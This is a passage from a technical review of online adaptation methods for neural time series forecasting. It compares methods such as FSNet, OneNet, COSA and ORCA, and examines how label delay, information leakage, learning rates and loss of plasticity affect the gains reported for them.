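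Pham and colleagues tried to get both fast adaptation and recall of old patterns with FSNet (Fast and Slow learning Network). Its backbone is a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which passes a series through layers of filters that slide along the time axis. The backbone learns by ordinary gradient steps. Each layer also has a small *adapter* network and a memory, which work as follows:

1. Average the gradients. A single example gives a noisy gradient g, so the layer keeps a running average, ĝ ← γĝ + (1 − γ)g, where γ is between 0 and 1.
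2. Turn the average into coefficients. The adapter cuts ĝ into equal chunks and maps each chunk to one number. These numbers form two sets, α and β.
3. Rescale the layer. The α values multiply the layer's weights, and the β values multiply its outputs.
4. Compare recent and older gradients. A second running average, ĝ′, uses a smaller γ and so reflects more recent data. The layer consults its memory only if the cosine of the angle between ĝ and ĝ′ is below −τ. With τ = 0.7, the two averages must point more than about 134 degrees apart.
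5. Read the memory, which holds 32 sets of coefficients from earlier in the series. The layer finds the two that best match its recent coefficients, combines them, and blends the result with the current coefficients. With τ = 0.7, the current ones get 70% of the weight.
6. Write the recent coefficients back into the same two places.

FSNet never declares a change. The adapter recomputes the coefficients from recent gradients throughout, so they can move quickly while the backbone moves slowly.

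The trigger in step 4 responds more to reversals than to change itself. Suppose the only parameter is the level in the step example, and the two averages keep 90% and 30% of their old value at each step. Before the change, the gradients are noise around zero. After it, nearly all of them push the level up, so the two averages soon agree and the layer does not access its memory. If the mean fell back to 0 ten steps later, the recent average would reverse at once while the older one lagged, and the layer would read its memory.

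Pham and colleagues measured the effects of the adapter and the memory on an artificial series in which the way each value depends on the previous one changes abruptly every 1,000 steps, and some earlier settings return. For one-step forecasts, the MSE was 3.32 when the network learned the coefficients directly, without the gradient averages. It fell to 1.73 with the adapter alone and 1.39 with both the adapter and the memory, so the adapter accounted for about four fifths of the improvement. The memory made little difference on road traffic data or when the artificial series changed gradually.

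### OneNet: two networks with changing weights

A year later, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) argued in *OneNet* that changing a network's parameters is not enough, because the best kind of network also changes over time. Some networks forecast each series only from its own past, while others also use relations between series, such as the load and oil temperature of an electrical transformer. These relations provide extra information, but a network can overfit them when there are many series. On the electricity use of 321 customers, a TCN that used relations had an MSE of 11.5 at 48 steps ahead, against 5.2 for one that treated each customer separately. On ETTh2, which has seven series, the TCN that used relations was slightly better (1.18 against 1.31).

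OneNet runs one network of each kind and takes a weighted average of their forecasts. It starts from the weights of the fixed-share algorithm without the sharing step, which change slowly when the other forecaster becomes better. In an example from the paper, the first of two forecasters has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1 for 50 rounds, and then the losses swap. With η = 1, the weights are not equal again until round 100. Fixed share, with a share of 0.01, would put more than half of the weight on the second forecaster five rounds after the swap.

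OneNet's solution is a second set of weights, which a small network computes from the latest forecasts and their outcome. The final weights are the sum of the two sets, rescaled. Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the small network trains by gradient descent on the error of the combined forecast. Each forecaster trains on its own error. If the forecasters trained on the combined error, one with a weight near zero would receive almost no gradient and would be out of date when its weight rose.

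### What the early results showed

The table gives MSEs from Zhang and colleagues. The last column averages over horizons of 1, 24 and 48 steps on four datasets: ETTh2, the electricity customers, weather data and a second transformer series. In these results, PatchTST normalises each window.

| Method | ETTh2, 1 step | ETTh2, 48 steps | Electricity, 1 step | Electricity, 48 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
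| TCN, plain updates | 0.502 | 1.183 | 3.309 | 11.534 | 2.522 |
| FSNet | 0.466 | 0.846 | 3.143 | 7.034 | 1.594 |
| PatchTST, frozen | 0.397 | 3.156 | 2.000 | 5.100 | 1.602 |
| PatchTST, plain updates | 0.360 | 2.670 | 1.988 | 5.060 | 1.510 |
| Equal average of OneNet's two networks | 0.381 | 0.595 | 2.458 | 3.309 | 0.918 |
| OneNet | 0.380 | 0.609 | 2.351 | 2.201 | 0.747 |

FSNet cut the error of plain updating by more than a third, and OneNet cut FSNet's by more than half. These gains looked like rapid progress at the time, but both papers measured them under immediate feedback, meaning that the network trained on all H outcomes right after each forecast. In real use, a forecaster predicting 48 steps ahead would still be waiting for 47 of those outcomes when it made its next forecast.

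When the forecast is one step ahead, the outcome is known by the next round, and the gains from online updating are much smaller. The frozen PatchTST beat FSNet on all four datasets, though by tiny margins on two. OneNet beat the frozen PatchTST by 2–4% on three datasets but was 18% worse on electricity.

The average also depends heavily on one dataset. The electricity series have much larger errors than the rest and account for 94% of OneNet's gain over FSNet. On the other three datasets together, the error fell by 19%. Averaging two different networks with equal weights, without learning the weights, produced about 80% of the overall gain.

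The benefits of updating and window normalisation partly overlap. With normalisation, updating PatchTST lowered its average error by only 6%. Without it, updating cut the error from the frozen model's 4.04 to 1.69. On three of the datasets, normalisation even interfered with updating at the longer horizons.

How a model is trained before deployment can matter more than how it is updated afterward. *Training on the Future* (2026), an audit of adaptation methods, trained PatchTST with two recipes and left it frozen. The recipes gave MSEs of 6.80 and 1.37 on ETTh2, and 119.6 and 4.76 on electricity. These differences were larger than any effect of adaptation the audit measured, so a large gain from updating may only mean that the starting model was poor.

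### Updating harder after an alarm

A fixed learning rate has to serve both quiet periods and changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*, instead keep the small updates and add a full re-tuning of the network when its errors rise. Their method, D3A, compares the mean of the most recent losses with the mean of all n losses since the last reset:

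z = (recent mean − overall mean)/(σ/√n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the losses. If z exceeds a threshold, the network trains thoroughly on recent examples and the record of losses starts again. The network also re-tunes on a fixed schedule.

This test becomes too sensitive as n grows, because it divides by the standard error of the long record although most of the randomness comes from the short one. Suppose n is 1,000, the recent window has 100 losses and the threshold is 3. If the losses are independent and nothing has changed, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of 0.095σ. The alarm goes off when the difference exceeds that same amount, so about one check in six would be a false alarm. D3A's gains may therefore come more from frequent extra training than from well-timed detection.

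Re-tuning on a few recent examples can make a model overfit them and forget earlier patterns, so D3A also trains on historical examples with random noise added to their inputs. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a linear model. If only the distribution of the inputs has changed, weights fitted to the old data are wrong because the old inputs have different variances and correlations from the new ones. Suitable noise can reduce this difference. This justification applies only if the same function links inputs to outcomes before and after the change, so it covers covariate shift but not concept drift.

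D3A lowered the average MSE of a plain TCN by 43.9% and of FSNet by 33.3%. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the feedback, the reductions were 32% for the TCN, 33.1% for FSNet and 22.2% for OneNet.

### Updating less often to save computation

A forecaster can also use an alarm to skip updates. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) forecasts the load on Alibaba's cloud servers, such as processor and memory use, four minutes ahead. It updates the network only when the network's average recent error exceeds its average error on validation data. It then takes a single gradient step and clears the list of recent errors. To create drift, the researchers multiplied the test data by a factor of up to 1.5, gradually or all at once. The table shows mean absolute errors on two datasets, one of whole machines and one of containers (isolated programs that share a machine).

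| When the network updates | Machines, gradual drift | Machines, sudden drift | Containers, gradual drift | Containers, sudden drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1699 | 0.1776 | 0.0329 | 0.1289 |
| Every eighth step | 0.1665 | 0.1684 | 0.0235 | 0.0383 |
| Every fifth step | 0.1662 | 0.1670 | 0.0208 | 0.0347 |
| After an alarm (AdaptLSTM) | 0.1678 | 0.1674 | 0.0159 | 0.0261 |
| Every step | 0.1639 | 0.1641 | 0.0147 | 0.0182 |

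Miao and colleagues report that, on the machine data, AdaptLSTM achieves 54% of the error reduction of constant updating with 20% of the computation. On the container data it achieves 96%. The 20% is the share of machines that the method selects as most affected, not a measurement of computation, and the gradient step uses all the machines. In their timings, total update time fell by 45% and total running time by 25%.

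The evidence is mixed on whether the alarm triggers updates at good times. On the container data, AdaptLSTM beat both fixed schedules under every kind of drift. On the machine data, updating every eighth step was more accurate than AdaptLSTM under three of the four kinds of drift, with about as many updates. Without artificial drift, AdaptLSTM achieved 35% of the gain from constant updating on the machine data and never raised an alarm on the container data.

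Standard detectors did worse. Two never raised an alarm, and a third, a variant of CUSUM, raised at most five in 301 steps. Miao and colleagues explain that these detectors were designed for the error rates of classifiers. On the machine data, the drift raised the average error by only about 5%, which is hard to detect when the errors are noisy. Updating on a schedule still helped, so adapting can be worthwhile even when the drift is too small to detect.

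### Learning rates that depend on novelty

Kumar, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *RG-TTA*, adjust the strength of each update to how unfamiliar the data look. Data arrive in batches of 750 observations. The method compares each batch with up to five earlier ones, using their distributions and summary statistics such as the mean, variance and correlation between neighbouring values. This gives a similarity between 0 and 1, which sets the learning rate:

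rate = base rate × (1 + 0.67 × (1 − similarity))

A completely new batch gets a rate 1.67 times as high as a familiar one. The method updates only the network's output layer, for at most 25 steps, and stops early when the loss hardly improves.

Across 14 datasets, four architectures and four horizons, the average MSE was 5.7% lower than with 20 steps at the base rate. Early stopping alone, without the varying rate, did slightly worse than the fixed 20 steps. Raising the factor from 0.67 to 1.5 lowered the error further. Kumar and colleagues argue that the gain comes from putting the larger steps in the right places. Their ablations don't include a fixed rate raised by the same average amount, so the base rate may simply have been too low.

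The method also stores earlier versions of the network so that it can reload one when a regime returns. It reloaded one for only 2.4% of batches, and never on an artificial series that cycles through three regimes, because the current network had already adapted well enough.

It did worse than the fixed rule on weather data, which drift gradually, and nearly always did worse on an artificial series in which only the volatility changes. This is probably because higher volatility makes a batch look new, which raises the learning rate. In a Kalman filter, noisier observations lower the gain instead.

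*Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method that updates a few scaling parameters without waiting for outcomes. The method perturbs each input slightly and takes gradient steps on the parameters to make the resulting forecasts vary less. When the forecasts vary more than they did on 80% of the validation data, it skips the gradient steps and only refreshes the network's internal means and variances.

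Updating the network to make its forecasts more stable helped under gradual drift but left large errors after a sudden change in a series' periodic pattern. A stable forecast can still be wrong. In the step example, a network that always forecasts 0 is already perfectly stable, so this method would never move it towards 3. In a related test on the daily direction of share prices, gradient updates on unlabelled data lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 46.3% for a fund of US technology shares, while refreshing the means and variances raised it to 52.5%.

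### Loss of plasticity

All these methods assume that the network can still learn when the data change. Networks that train for a very long time can lose this ability, a problem researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, which makes a network do badly on old data, loss of plasticity makes it do badly on new data.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect with a sequence of equally hard tasks. In each task, the same network learned to tell apart a new pair of image classes, such as cats and houses. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network or worse, whatever the learning rate. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

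In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, five more at a time. At first it did better than a new network trained on the same images. After 40 kinds it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third experiment, a standard algorithm trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse.

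Dohare and colleagues found three symptoms inside the networks:

- Many units had become dormant, meaning that they were almost never active. Such a unit receives almost no gradient, so it rarely recovers.
- The remaining units had become more alike.
- The weights had grown.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links growing weights to a smaller effective learning rate. In a layer with normalised outputs, only the direction of the weights matters, so if the weights double in size, a plain gradient step turns them by only a quarter as much. The paper reports that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the network's ability to learn.

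Of the remedies Dohare and colleagues tested, *continual backpropagation* worked best. It is ordinary training, except that each step resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases. Adam and normalisation, both common in online forecasting, made the problem worse.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to forecasting, because the experiments used images and a simulated robot, and most of them switched tasks abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the data change gradually. According to *FIRE* (2026), linear networks do not lose plasticity at all, so methods that update only a linear output layer should avoid the problem.

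The forecasting studies above were not designed to detect loss of plasticity. A direct test would compare a network after long updating with a new one trained on the same data, as in the experiment with 100 kinds of image. The comparison by Kumar and colleagues comes closest. In 71% of cases, their updated networks beat networks retrained from scratch on all the data so far, but the updates covered at most ten batches and changed only the output layer. An online forecaster updated hourly takes about 8,800 steps a year, and one updated every minute takes over 500,000. If forecasters lose plasticity, those for high-frequency data should show it first.

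## Learning when outcomes arrive late

Most experiments in the last section used immediate feedback, which in practice is available only for forecasts one step ahead. Suppose a network forecasts the next 96 steps at every step. Its forecast from step 100 covers steps 101 to 196, so the full outcome is known only at step 196. At step 101, when the next forecast is due, only the first of those 96 values is known. A network that trains on all 96 at that point uses 95 future values, which are also the first 95 values it is about to forecast.

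The *label delay* is the wait for a forecast's complete outcome. For an H-step forecast, it is at least H steps, and longer if the readings need checking first. Using values that nobody could know yet is *information leakage*. Without leakage, the newest complete example at step t is the forecast made at step t − H, or an earlier one if checking adds to the delay.

The step example shows how leakage distorts an experiment. Suppose a frozen model forecasts 0 for all 96 steps, and we add an offset equal to the average error of the newest forecast available for training. With leakage, the offset at step 100 comes from the forecast issued at step 99, whose outcomes run from step 100 to step 195. All but one of these outcomes belong to the new regime, so the expected offset is 2.97 before any observation from that regime has arrived. Without leakage, the expected offset doesn't reach 2.97 until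 step 195.

### How much of the gain was leakage

In *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhao and Shen (2025) updated three networks with and without leakage on five benchmarks. Removing the leakage raised the MSE by 107% on average, and the gap tended to grow with the horizon. The table gives the MSE for 96-step forecasts on two of the benchmarks. Its figures for the frozen models come from *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2027), which uses the same settings. For FSNet and OneNet, the frozen model is the plain TCN that both build on.

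| Network | ETTh2, leaky | ETTh2, delayed | ETTh2, frozen | Electricity, leaky | Electricity, delayed | Electricity, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 1.09 | 6.21 | 6.02 | 5.98 | 12.94 | 58.73 |
| OneNet | 0.99 | 8.26 | 6.02 | 3.09 | 15.93 | 58.73 |
| PatchTST | 4.37 | 5.77 | 6.18 | 5.60 | 5.79 | 6.04 |

OneNet goes from the lowest error to the highest when the leakage is removed. Zhao and Shen attribute this to its many parameters, which they say make it overfit the few recent examples. On ETTh2, FSNet and OneNet did worse than a network that never updates. On electricity they did much better than the frozen TCN, but the TCN was very inaccurate, and a frozen PatchTST beat FSNet and OneNet.

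Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act Now*, found that online methods fit current data too closely once the leakage is removed. Their errors then have large peaks, and they can perform worse overall than an offline model. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, point out a second fault in the usual protocol. The network has already trained on all but one step of each forecast it is scored on, so only that step lies in the future.

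### What an old error is worth

A small calculation shows why delay reduces accuracy so much. Suppose a frozen model's errors persist, with a correlation of r = 0.99ᵈ between errors d steps apart. With a delay of d, the newest error available for correcting a forecast is from d steps earlier. Adding that error to the forecast leaves an error variance of 2(1 − r) times the original, while adding only r times that error leaves 1 − r² times the original.

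| Delay (steps) | Correlation with the old error | Variance left, full correction | Variance left, scaled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 48 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 96 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.85 |

A leaky experiment gives a result close to the first row, where almost all of the error disappears. The full correction helps only when the correlation is above one half, and at a delay of 96 steps it makes the forecasts worse. The scaled correction does no harm on average, but the forecaster has to know how long errors last.

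*Training on the Future* found the same tendency in real data. As the delay grew, the best learning rate fell and the best forgetting factor rose, so adaptation had to be more cautious. After a lasting jump, however, the old error remains the right correction for as long as the new regime holds, and the delay only postpones that correction.

### Learning from partly observed outcomes

Waiting for complete outcomes wastes information. Each new observation gives the actual value for the first step of the latest forecast, the second step of the one before it, and the 96th step of the forecast issued 96 steps ago. Intercept correction, which central banks use, needs only the latest one-step error, so it can be applied without waiting. Networks that output all H values at once usually train on complete outcomes, and several methods try to avoid this delay.

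Act-Now (Liang and colleagues) and Dual-Stream Online Forecasting, or DSOF (Lau and colleagues), both combine two streams of updates. The slow stream trains on earlier forecasts whose outcomes are complete, which DSOF samples by experience replay. The fast stream trains on recent forecasts immediately, using estimates for outcomes that haven't arrived. In Act-Now, the target for each of these forecasts is the values observed so far, followed by the network's newest forecast for the remaining steps. DSOF's fast stream uses a temporal-difference loss, a technique from reinforcement learning that also trains earlier predictions towards later ones.

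Liang and colleagues state that using these substitute outcomes assumes forecasts from newer inputs are better. That is plausible if the network's forecast follows its look-back window. In the step example, a network that always forecasts 0 gets a target of 3.2 for step 101 and 0 for each of the 95 steps after it. These targets average 0.03, so the fast stream mostly trains the network to repeat its own forecasts.

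In the experiments of Lau and colleagues, DSOF ranked among the top two online methods. A later comparison by Li and colleagues was much less favourable. DSOF had a higher MSE than the frozen model in 25 of 30 settings with transformers, but in only 2 of 15 with the weaker TCN. Li and colleagues were testing a competing method and may not have tuned DSOF as well as possible, but the difference between the networks is still large.

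TAFAS, the test-time adaptation method of Kim and colleagues, leaves the forecaster frozen and trains two small modules, one before it and one after it. Each module computes, separately for every variable,

x + tanh(α)(Wx + b)

where x is the look-back window or the forecast. The matrix W and the vector b start at zero, so the modules change nothing at first, and the number α controls how strongly the correction counts. The procedure is as follows:

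1. Find the dominant cycle in the look-back window with a Fourier transform. If a window of 96 hourly values contains a daily cycle, the period p is 24.
2. Issue forecasts for p more steps and collect them in a batch.
3. Update the modules on the first p outcomes of the oldest forecast in the batch, together with the latest earlier batch whose outcomes are complete.
4. Recompute the forecasts in the batch and replace the values for steps that still lie in the future.

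With a 96-step horizon, step 4 revises the last 72 values of the oldest forecast. By then 24 steps have passed, and the forecaster could instead issue a new forecast with those 24 observations in its look-back window. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on the steps that both cover. The new forecast was generally more accurate than the revised one, and forecasts issued partway through the batch were often as good. Partly observed outcomes thus seem to help more as inputs than as training targets, and Wang and colleagues conclude that adapters should train only on complete outcomes.

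### Adjusting the network to the current input

PROCEED, the method of Zhao and Shen, does not wait for outcomes to reveal a change. It looks for the change in the inputs:

1. Take a gradient step on the newest example with a complete outcome, which is at least H steps old.
2. Summarise that example and the current look-back window as two vectors, and take the difference as an estimate of the drift since then.
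3. Feed the difference through a small network that outputs a few coefficients.
4. Rescale the forecaster's parameters with these coefficients, only for the current forecast.

To train the small network, Zhao and Shen create many artificial examples of drift by shuffling the historical data. PROCEED cut the average error of different forecasters by 21.9% and did 10.9% better than other online methods.

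The method can respond only to changes that appear in the look-back window, so it misses concept drift that leaves the window unchanged. The small network must also have been trained on similar changes, so the method is better suited to regimes that recur.

Unmix Drift keeps this scheme but measures the drift differently. PROCEED condenses each of the two inputs into one vector before comparing them, which can hide changes that cancel out. Li and colleagues instead split each representation into two learned components, compare the inputs one component at a time, and give more weight to the component that changed more. Their MSE was lower than PROCEED's in 44 of 45 settings, by 2.7% on average.

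The largest gain, 12% for a TCN on road traffic, may be unreliable. In the same table, PROCEED and DSOF have identical MSEs for that network and dataset at all three horizons but different absolute errors, so one row may be a copying error. PROCEED and Unmix Drift take 1.6 to 2.6 times as long per step as plain updating.

Plain updating did better in this comparison than one might expect from the results for FSNet and OneNet. Ordinary gradient steps on complete, delayed outcomes beat the frozen model in 42 of the 45 settings. For PatchTST, the reduction in error ranged from 0.5% on traffic to 27% on ETTh2. The frozen models had trained on only the first 20% of each series, which left a lot to learn from the other 80%.

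### Where later adapters act

Other methods keep the forecaster frozen and differ mainly in what they correct and how strongly:

- PETSA has modules before and after the forecaster, like TAFAS, but with far fewer parameters and a modified loss.
- DynaTTA changes the speed of adaptation. It sets the learning rate from three signals: how far recent data have moved from the data just before them, how far they have moved from the training data, and how unusual the latest loss is.
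- ADAPT-Z, from *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025), corrects the features, which are the numbers that the network computes from the window before it turns them into a forecast.
- COSA, from Im and Kwon (2026), in *COSA*, corrects only the final forecast. One linear layer takes the frozen forecast and ten averages of recent observations and outputs a correction, and a single gate scales it.

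COSA has the simplest design. Im and Kwon report errors 14–17% lower than those of frozen models, with the largest gains at the longest horizons. Wang and colleagues show that when the horizon is long compared with the batch, COSA's updates can use outcomes that overlap with the next forecasts, although Im and Kwon describe their protocol as free of leakage.

The exchange-rate results support the same conclusion. For forecasts 720 days ahead, COSA cut the MSE of iTransformer from 0.854 to 0.342, a 60% reduction, while TAFAS cut it by 3%. The benchmark has about 7,600 daily values, and the last fifth is the test period, enough for roughly 800 such forecasts. The first complete outcome arrives after 720 days, so only about 80 forecasts could have been made after an update on complete outcomes. Even if those 80 had been perfect, the average error could hardly have fallen by 60%. Partly observed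 outcomes would not explain the gain either, since each forecast step has its own weights in the linear layer.

### Published adapters under an enforced delay

*Training on the Future* tested TAFAS, PETSA, DynaTTA and COSA using their released code, modified so that no update could use an outcome before it became available. The forecasts were 24 steps long, and outcomes became available for updates after 24, 48 or 96 steps. As a reference, the paper also tested simpler adapters with a delay of 1 step, which leaks future outcomes into the updates. One of these adapters adds a smoothed average of past errors to each forecast. On ETTh2, its MSE was 83% higher without leakage than with it for a linear forecaster, and 110% higher for PatchTST.

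The study also included two correctors that don't use gradient steps. One is a bank of six least-squares filters with different forgetting factors. Each filter combines the frozen forecast with the last value and the value one season earlier, and the final forecast is the median of the six results and the frozen forecast. The other, based on a method called ELF, fits a linear forecaster to the incoming data and mixes its forecasts with the frozen ones according to their recent errors. The table gives the MSE at the minimum delay of 24 steps. A dash means the method was too slow to run.

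| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | – |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| Bank of least-squares filters | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
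| Linear forecaster, mixed | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | – | – |
| Last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
| Value one season earlier | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |

All four published adapters beat the frozen model on ETTm1, although PETSA's gain was tiny. But repeating the value from one day earlier also beat the frozen model there by a wide margin, so the model had an obvious flaw to correct. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant gain from a published adapter was 0.5%, by TAFAS on traffic, and it became a loss at longer delays. On electricity, all four adapters were significantly worse than the frozen model.

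On ETTh2, repeating the last observed value was more accurate than the frozen model and all four adapters. Longer delays increased the error. COSA's MSE rose from 1.73 at a delay of 24 to 2.13 at 96, and the filter bank's rose from 1.51 to 1.75. The mixed linear forecaster ended at 1.33, close to the frozen model's 1.37, because the weighting shifted back to the frozen model as the linear forecaster got worse.

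COSA did better on ETTm1 with a delay of 48 steps (0.90) than with a delay of 24 (1.02). The longer delay switched off its updates on partly observed outcomes, and those updates had apparently made its forecasts worse. This fits what Wang and colleagues found about TAFAS.

Delay also affects how to combine forecasters. Algorithms such as fixed share weight forecasters by their past losses, but under delay the losses that show a forecaster has started to fail arrive up to d steps late. Choosing the filter with the lowest loss so far gave an MSE of 2.75 on ETTh2 and 10.52 on weather, compared with 1.29 and 1.41 for the frozen linear forecaster. The median of the filters' forecasts needs no feedback, and a few failing filters cannot dominate it. It fails when most of the filters are slightly wrong, as on ETTh2. On electricity, where the filter with the fastest forgetting was best throughout,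 choosing by past loss beat the median by 10%.

The gradient methods also took longer to run. DynaTTA was the only published adapter to beat the filter bank significantly, and it did so on one dataset at the shortest delay. Each of its updates took about 2,500 times as long as the filter bank's.

### The starting model and the learning rate

Fujimoto and Nishi (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Shape the Measured Benefit of Online Adaptation*, measured how much a poor starting model inflates the benefit of adaptation. They trained forecasters on the first half of each of six series, including readings from building sensors and energy meters, for between 50 and 50,000 steps. They then compared each forecaster with an updated copy on the second half. Both issued a forecast every H steps, so the outcome of each forecast was complete by the time they issued the next. The table shows the percentage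 by which updating lowered the MSE.

| Series and forecaster | 50 training steps | Best-trained frozen model | 50,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2, linear | 21.0 | −0.2 | 4.6 |
| ETTm2, PatchTST | 28.7 | 8.7 | 30.6 |
| Energy meters, linear | 17.6 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Energy meters, PatchTST | 20.8 | 11.6 | 24.1 |
| Building sensors, PatchTST | 50.3 | 49.7 | 63.0 |

Online updates partly make up for missing training in an undertrained network, and they reverse some of the overfitting to old data in an overtrained one. On ETTm2, the benefit of updating a network trained for an amount between these extremes is less than a third as large. On the building sensor data, however, updating halved the error even for the best-trained network. The temperatures in that dataset rise from winter to spring, so the test period lies outside the range of the training data.

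Forecasters can choose how long to train a model without using future data. Fujimoto and Nishi held back the latest 20% of the training period and stopped training when the error on that portion was lowest. The estimated benefit differed by at most 3.4 percentage points from the benefit with the best training length chosen in hindsight.

The learning rate mattered even more. Updating with Adam at the common default rate of 0.001 left the model worse than the frozen one in 174 of 360 runs. Rehearsing the updates on the held-back data and picking the best rate cut these failures to 4, and a fixed rate of 0.0001 cut them to 2. Gradient descent with momentum was less sensitive, with 29 failures at the default rate and 7 after rehearsal. An experiment that compares optimisers at one shared rate therefore mostly measures how well that rate suits each optimiser. OneNet used 0.001 by default and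 FSNet used 0.0001.

Fujimoto and Nishi also reproduced the effect of leakage. When PatchTST forecast ETTh2 at every step, updating the model appeared to cut the error by 24.2% with leakage but raised it by 15.6% without leakage. Updating at every step also did worse than updating once per horizon, possibly because it takes up to H times as many update steps at the same learning rate.

Updating also takes memory, because the device must store gradients and the optimiser's running averages. For the building sensors, updating all of PatchTST with Adam needed 1,028 kB for these and cut the error by 52.5%. Updating only a simple input correction and the output layer, with momentum, needed 136 kB and cut the error by 42.1%. Memory use can determine which methods fit on a smart meter, but it does not bias the comparison.

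The choice of meters can also distort the result. At one site, updating PatchTST cut the error by 13.5% on the 15 meters with the fewest gaps and by 42.8% on the 15 with the most. The researchers filled each gap with the last reading, so almost half of the readings in the second group equal the one before. Updating makes it easy for the model to learn these flat stretches, but that benefit is little evidence of better forecasts of real energy use.

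### How often adapted models lose

*Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng, 2026) compares adaptation methods with a frozen model on 18 combinations of three forecasters and six datasets, averaging the error over horizons from 96 to 720 steps. TAFAS had a higher error than the frozen model in 8 combinations, COSA in 5, and the paper's own method, CoRE, in 2.

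Existing adapters treat each variable separately, although a shift often affects several at once. CoRE shares information between variables by adding the average correction across all variables as an input to each variable's own correction. It does not mix the forecasts themselves, because that would spread one variable's errors to the others, and nobody could detect this until the outcomes arrived. Across 168 settings, CoRE reduced the MSE by 25.8% compared with the frozen model and by 10.6% compared with COSA.

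These counts probably overstate the performance of both COSA and CoRE, which builds on it. Deng and colleagues state that their adapters update only when outcomes are available, but the exchange-rate results show the same implausible pattern as COSA's. For iTransformer at 720 days, the MSE falls from 0.914 to 0.223 with COSA and to 0.196 with CoRE. At 96 steps, where seeing outcomes early would help less, COSA was worse than the frozen model in several settings. TAFAS's count of 8 failures in 18 does not have this problem, and it agrees with the near-zero average effect in *Training on the Future*.

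### Correcting the errors of pretrained models

The most consistent evidence in favour of adaptation comes from time series foundation models, large forecasters that their developers pretrain on many series and that users apply to new ones without refitting. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Context of Errors*, corrected the forecasts of five recent ones without access to their parameters, as a customer of a commercial forecasting service would have to. Their method, ORCA, works in three parts:

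- A linear model takes the look-back window and the frozen forecast, and predicts the forecast's error.
- Every H steps, the linear model trains on past forecasts with complete outcomes, and recent ones have a higher chance of selection. A penalty keeps it close to its previous version as long as it has been doing well.
- A router weights the corrected and the original forecast by their recent average errors.

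The weight of the corrected forecast is

e^(−a/τ) / (e^(−a/τ) + e^(−b/τ))

where a and b are the recent errors of the corrected and original forecasts, and τ is 0.1. If the correction's error is lower by 0.1, it gets 73% of the weight. If it is higher by 0.1, it gets 27%.

The experiments covered eight datasets and horizons of 30, 96 and 336 steps. ORCA lowered the MSE in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, by 6.3% on average. Results ranged from a 21.2% reduction to a 3.3% increase. Without the router, the average reduction on six of the datasets fell from 6.5% to 5.2%, so most of the improvement came from the correction.

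A version of the correction that predicted future errors only from past errors made the forecasts 0.7% worse on average, while the version with the window and the frozen forecast improved them by 6.5%. This fits the calculation above, in which an old error becomes less useful as the delay grows. The window and the forecast are both current, so a rule such as "this model forecasts too low after a cold night" can stay useful even when the last known error is out of date.

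### Where adaptation gains and where it loses

Much of the difference between these studies comes from how flawed the frozen model was. In Dai and colleagues' results, the foundation model with the highest error gained the most from correction on six of the eight datasets. On weather data, Moirai 2.0 had the highest MSE and gained 21.2%, while Sundial had the lowest and gained 1.7%. After correction, the five models' errors were much closer together. In *Training on the Future*, the adapters improved forecasts on the one dataset where the frozen model was worse than repeating yesterday's value, and made them worse on electricity, where the frozen model was already good.

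For an adapter to help, the model's flaw must be large and must also last longer than the delay before outcomes arrive. On ETTh2, the frozen model was worse than forecasting the last value, yet the published adapters could not improve on it. That series drifts a lot, so the errors an adapter learns from may no longer apply to the next forecast. A correction that depends on current inputs can partly compensate for this, but even ORCA gained only 0.3% on ETTh2.

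Some of the losses are avoidable. Methods that can fall back on the frozen model, such as the mixed linear forecaster and ORCA, had small losses at worst, as did ordinary updating with a rehearsed learning rate. The adapters that lost most, such as COSA on ETTh2 and PETSA on electricity, had no safeguard based on recent accuracy and ran with default settings.

All these figures are averages over long test periods, so they give little information about the days after an abrupt change. Dai and colleagues leave such shifts to future work. A label delay also does the most damage after these shifts. In the step example, the offset that waits for complete 96-step outcomes is still 1.5 too low 48 steps after the change.

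## Adapting without changing the model's weights

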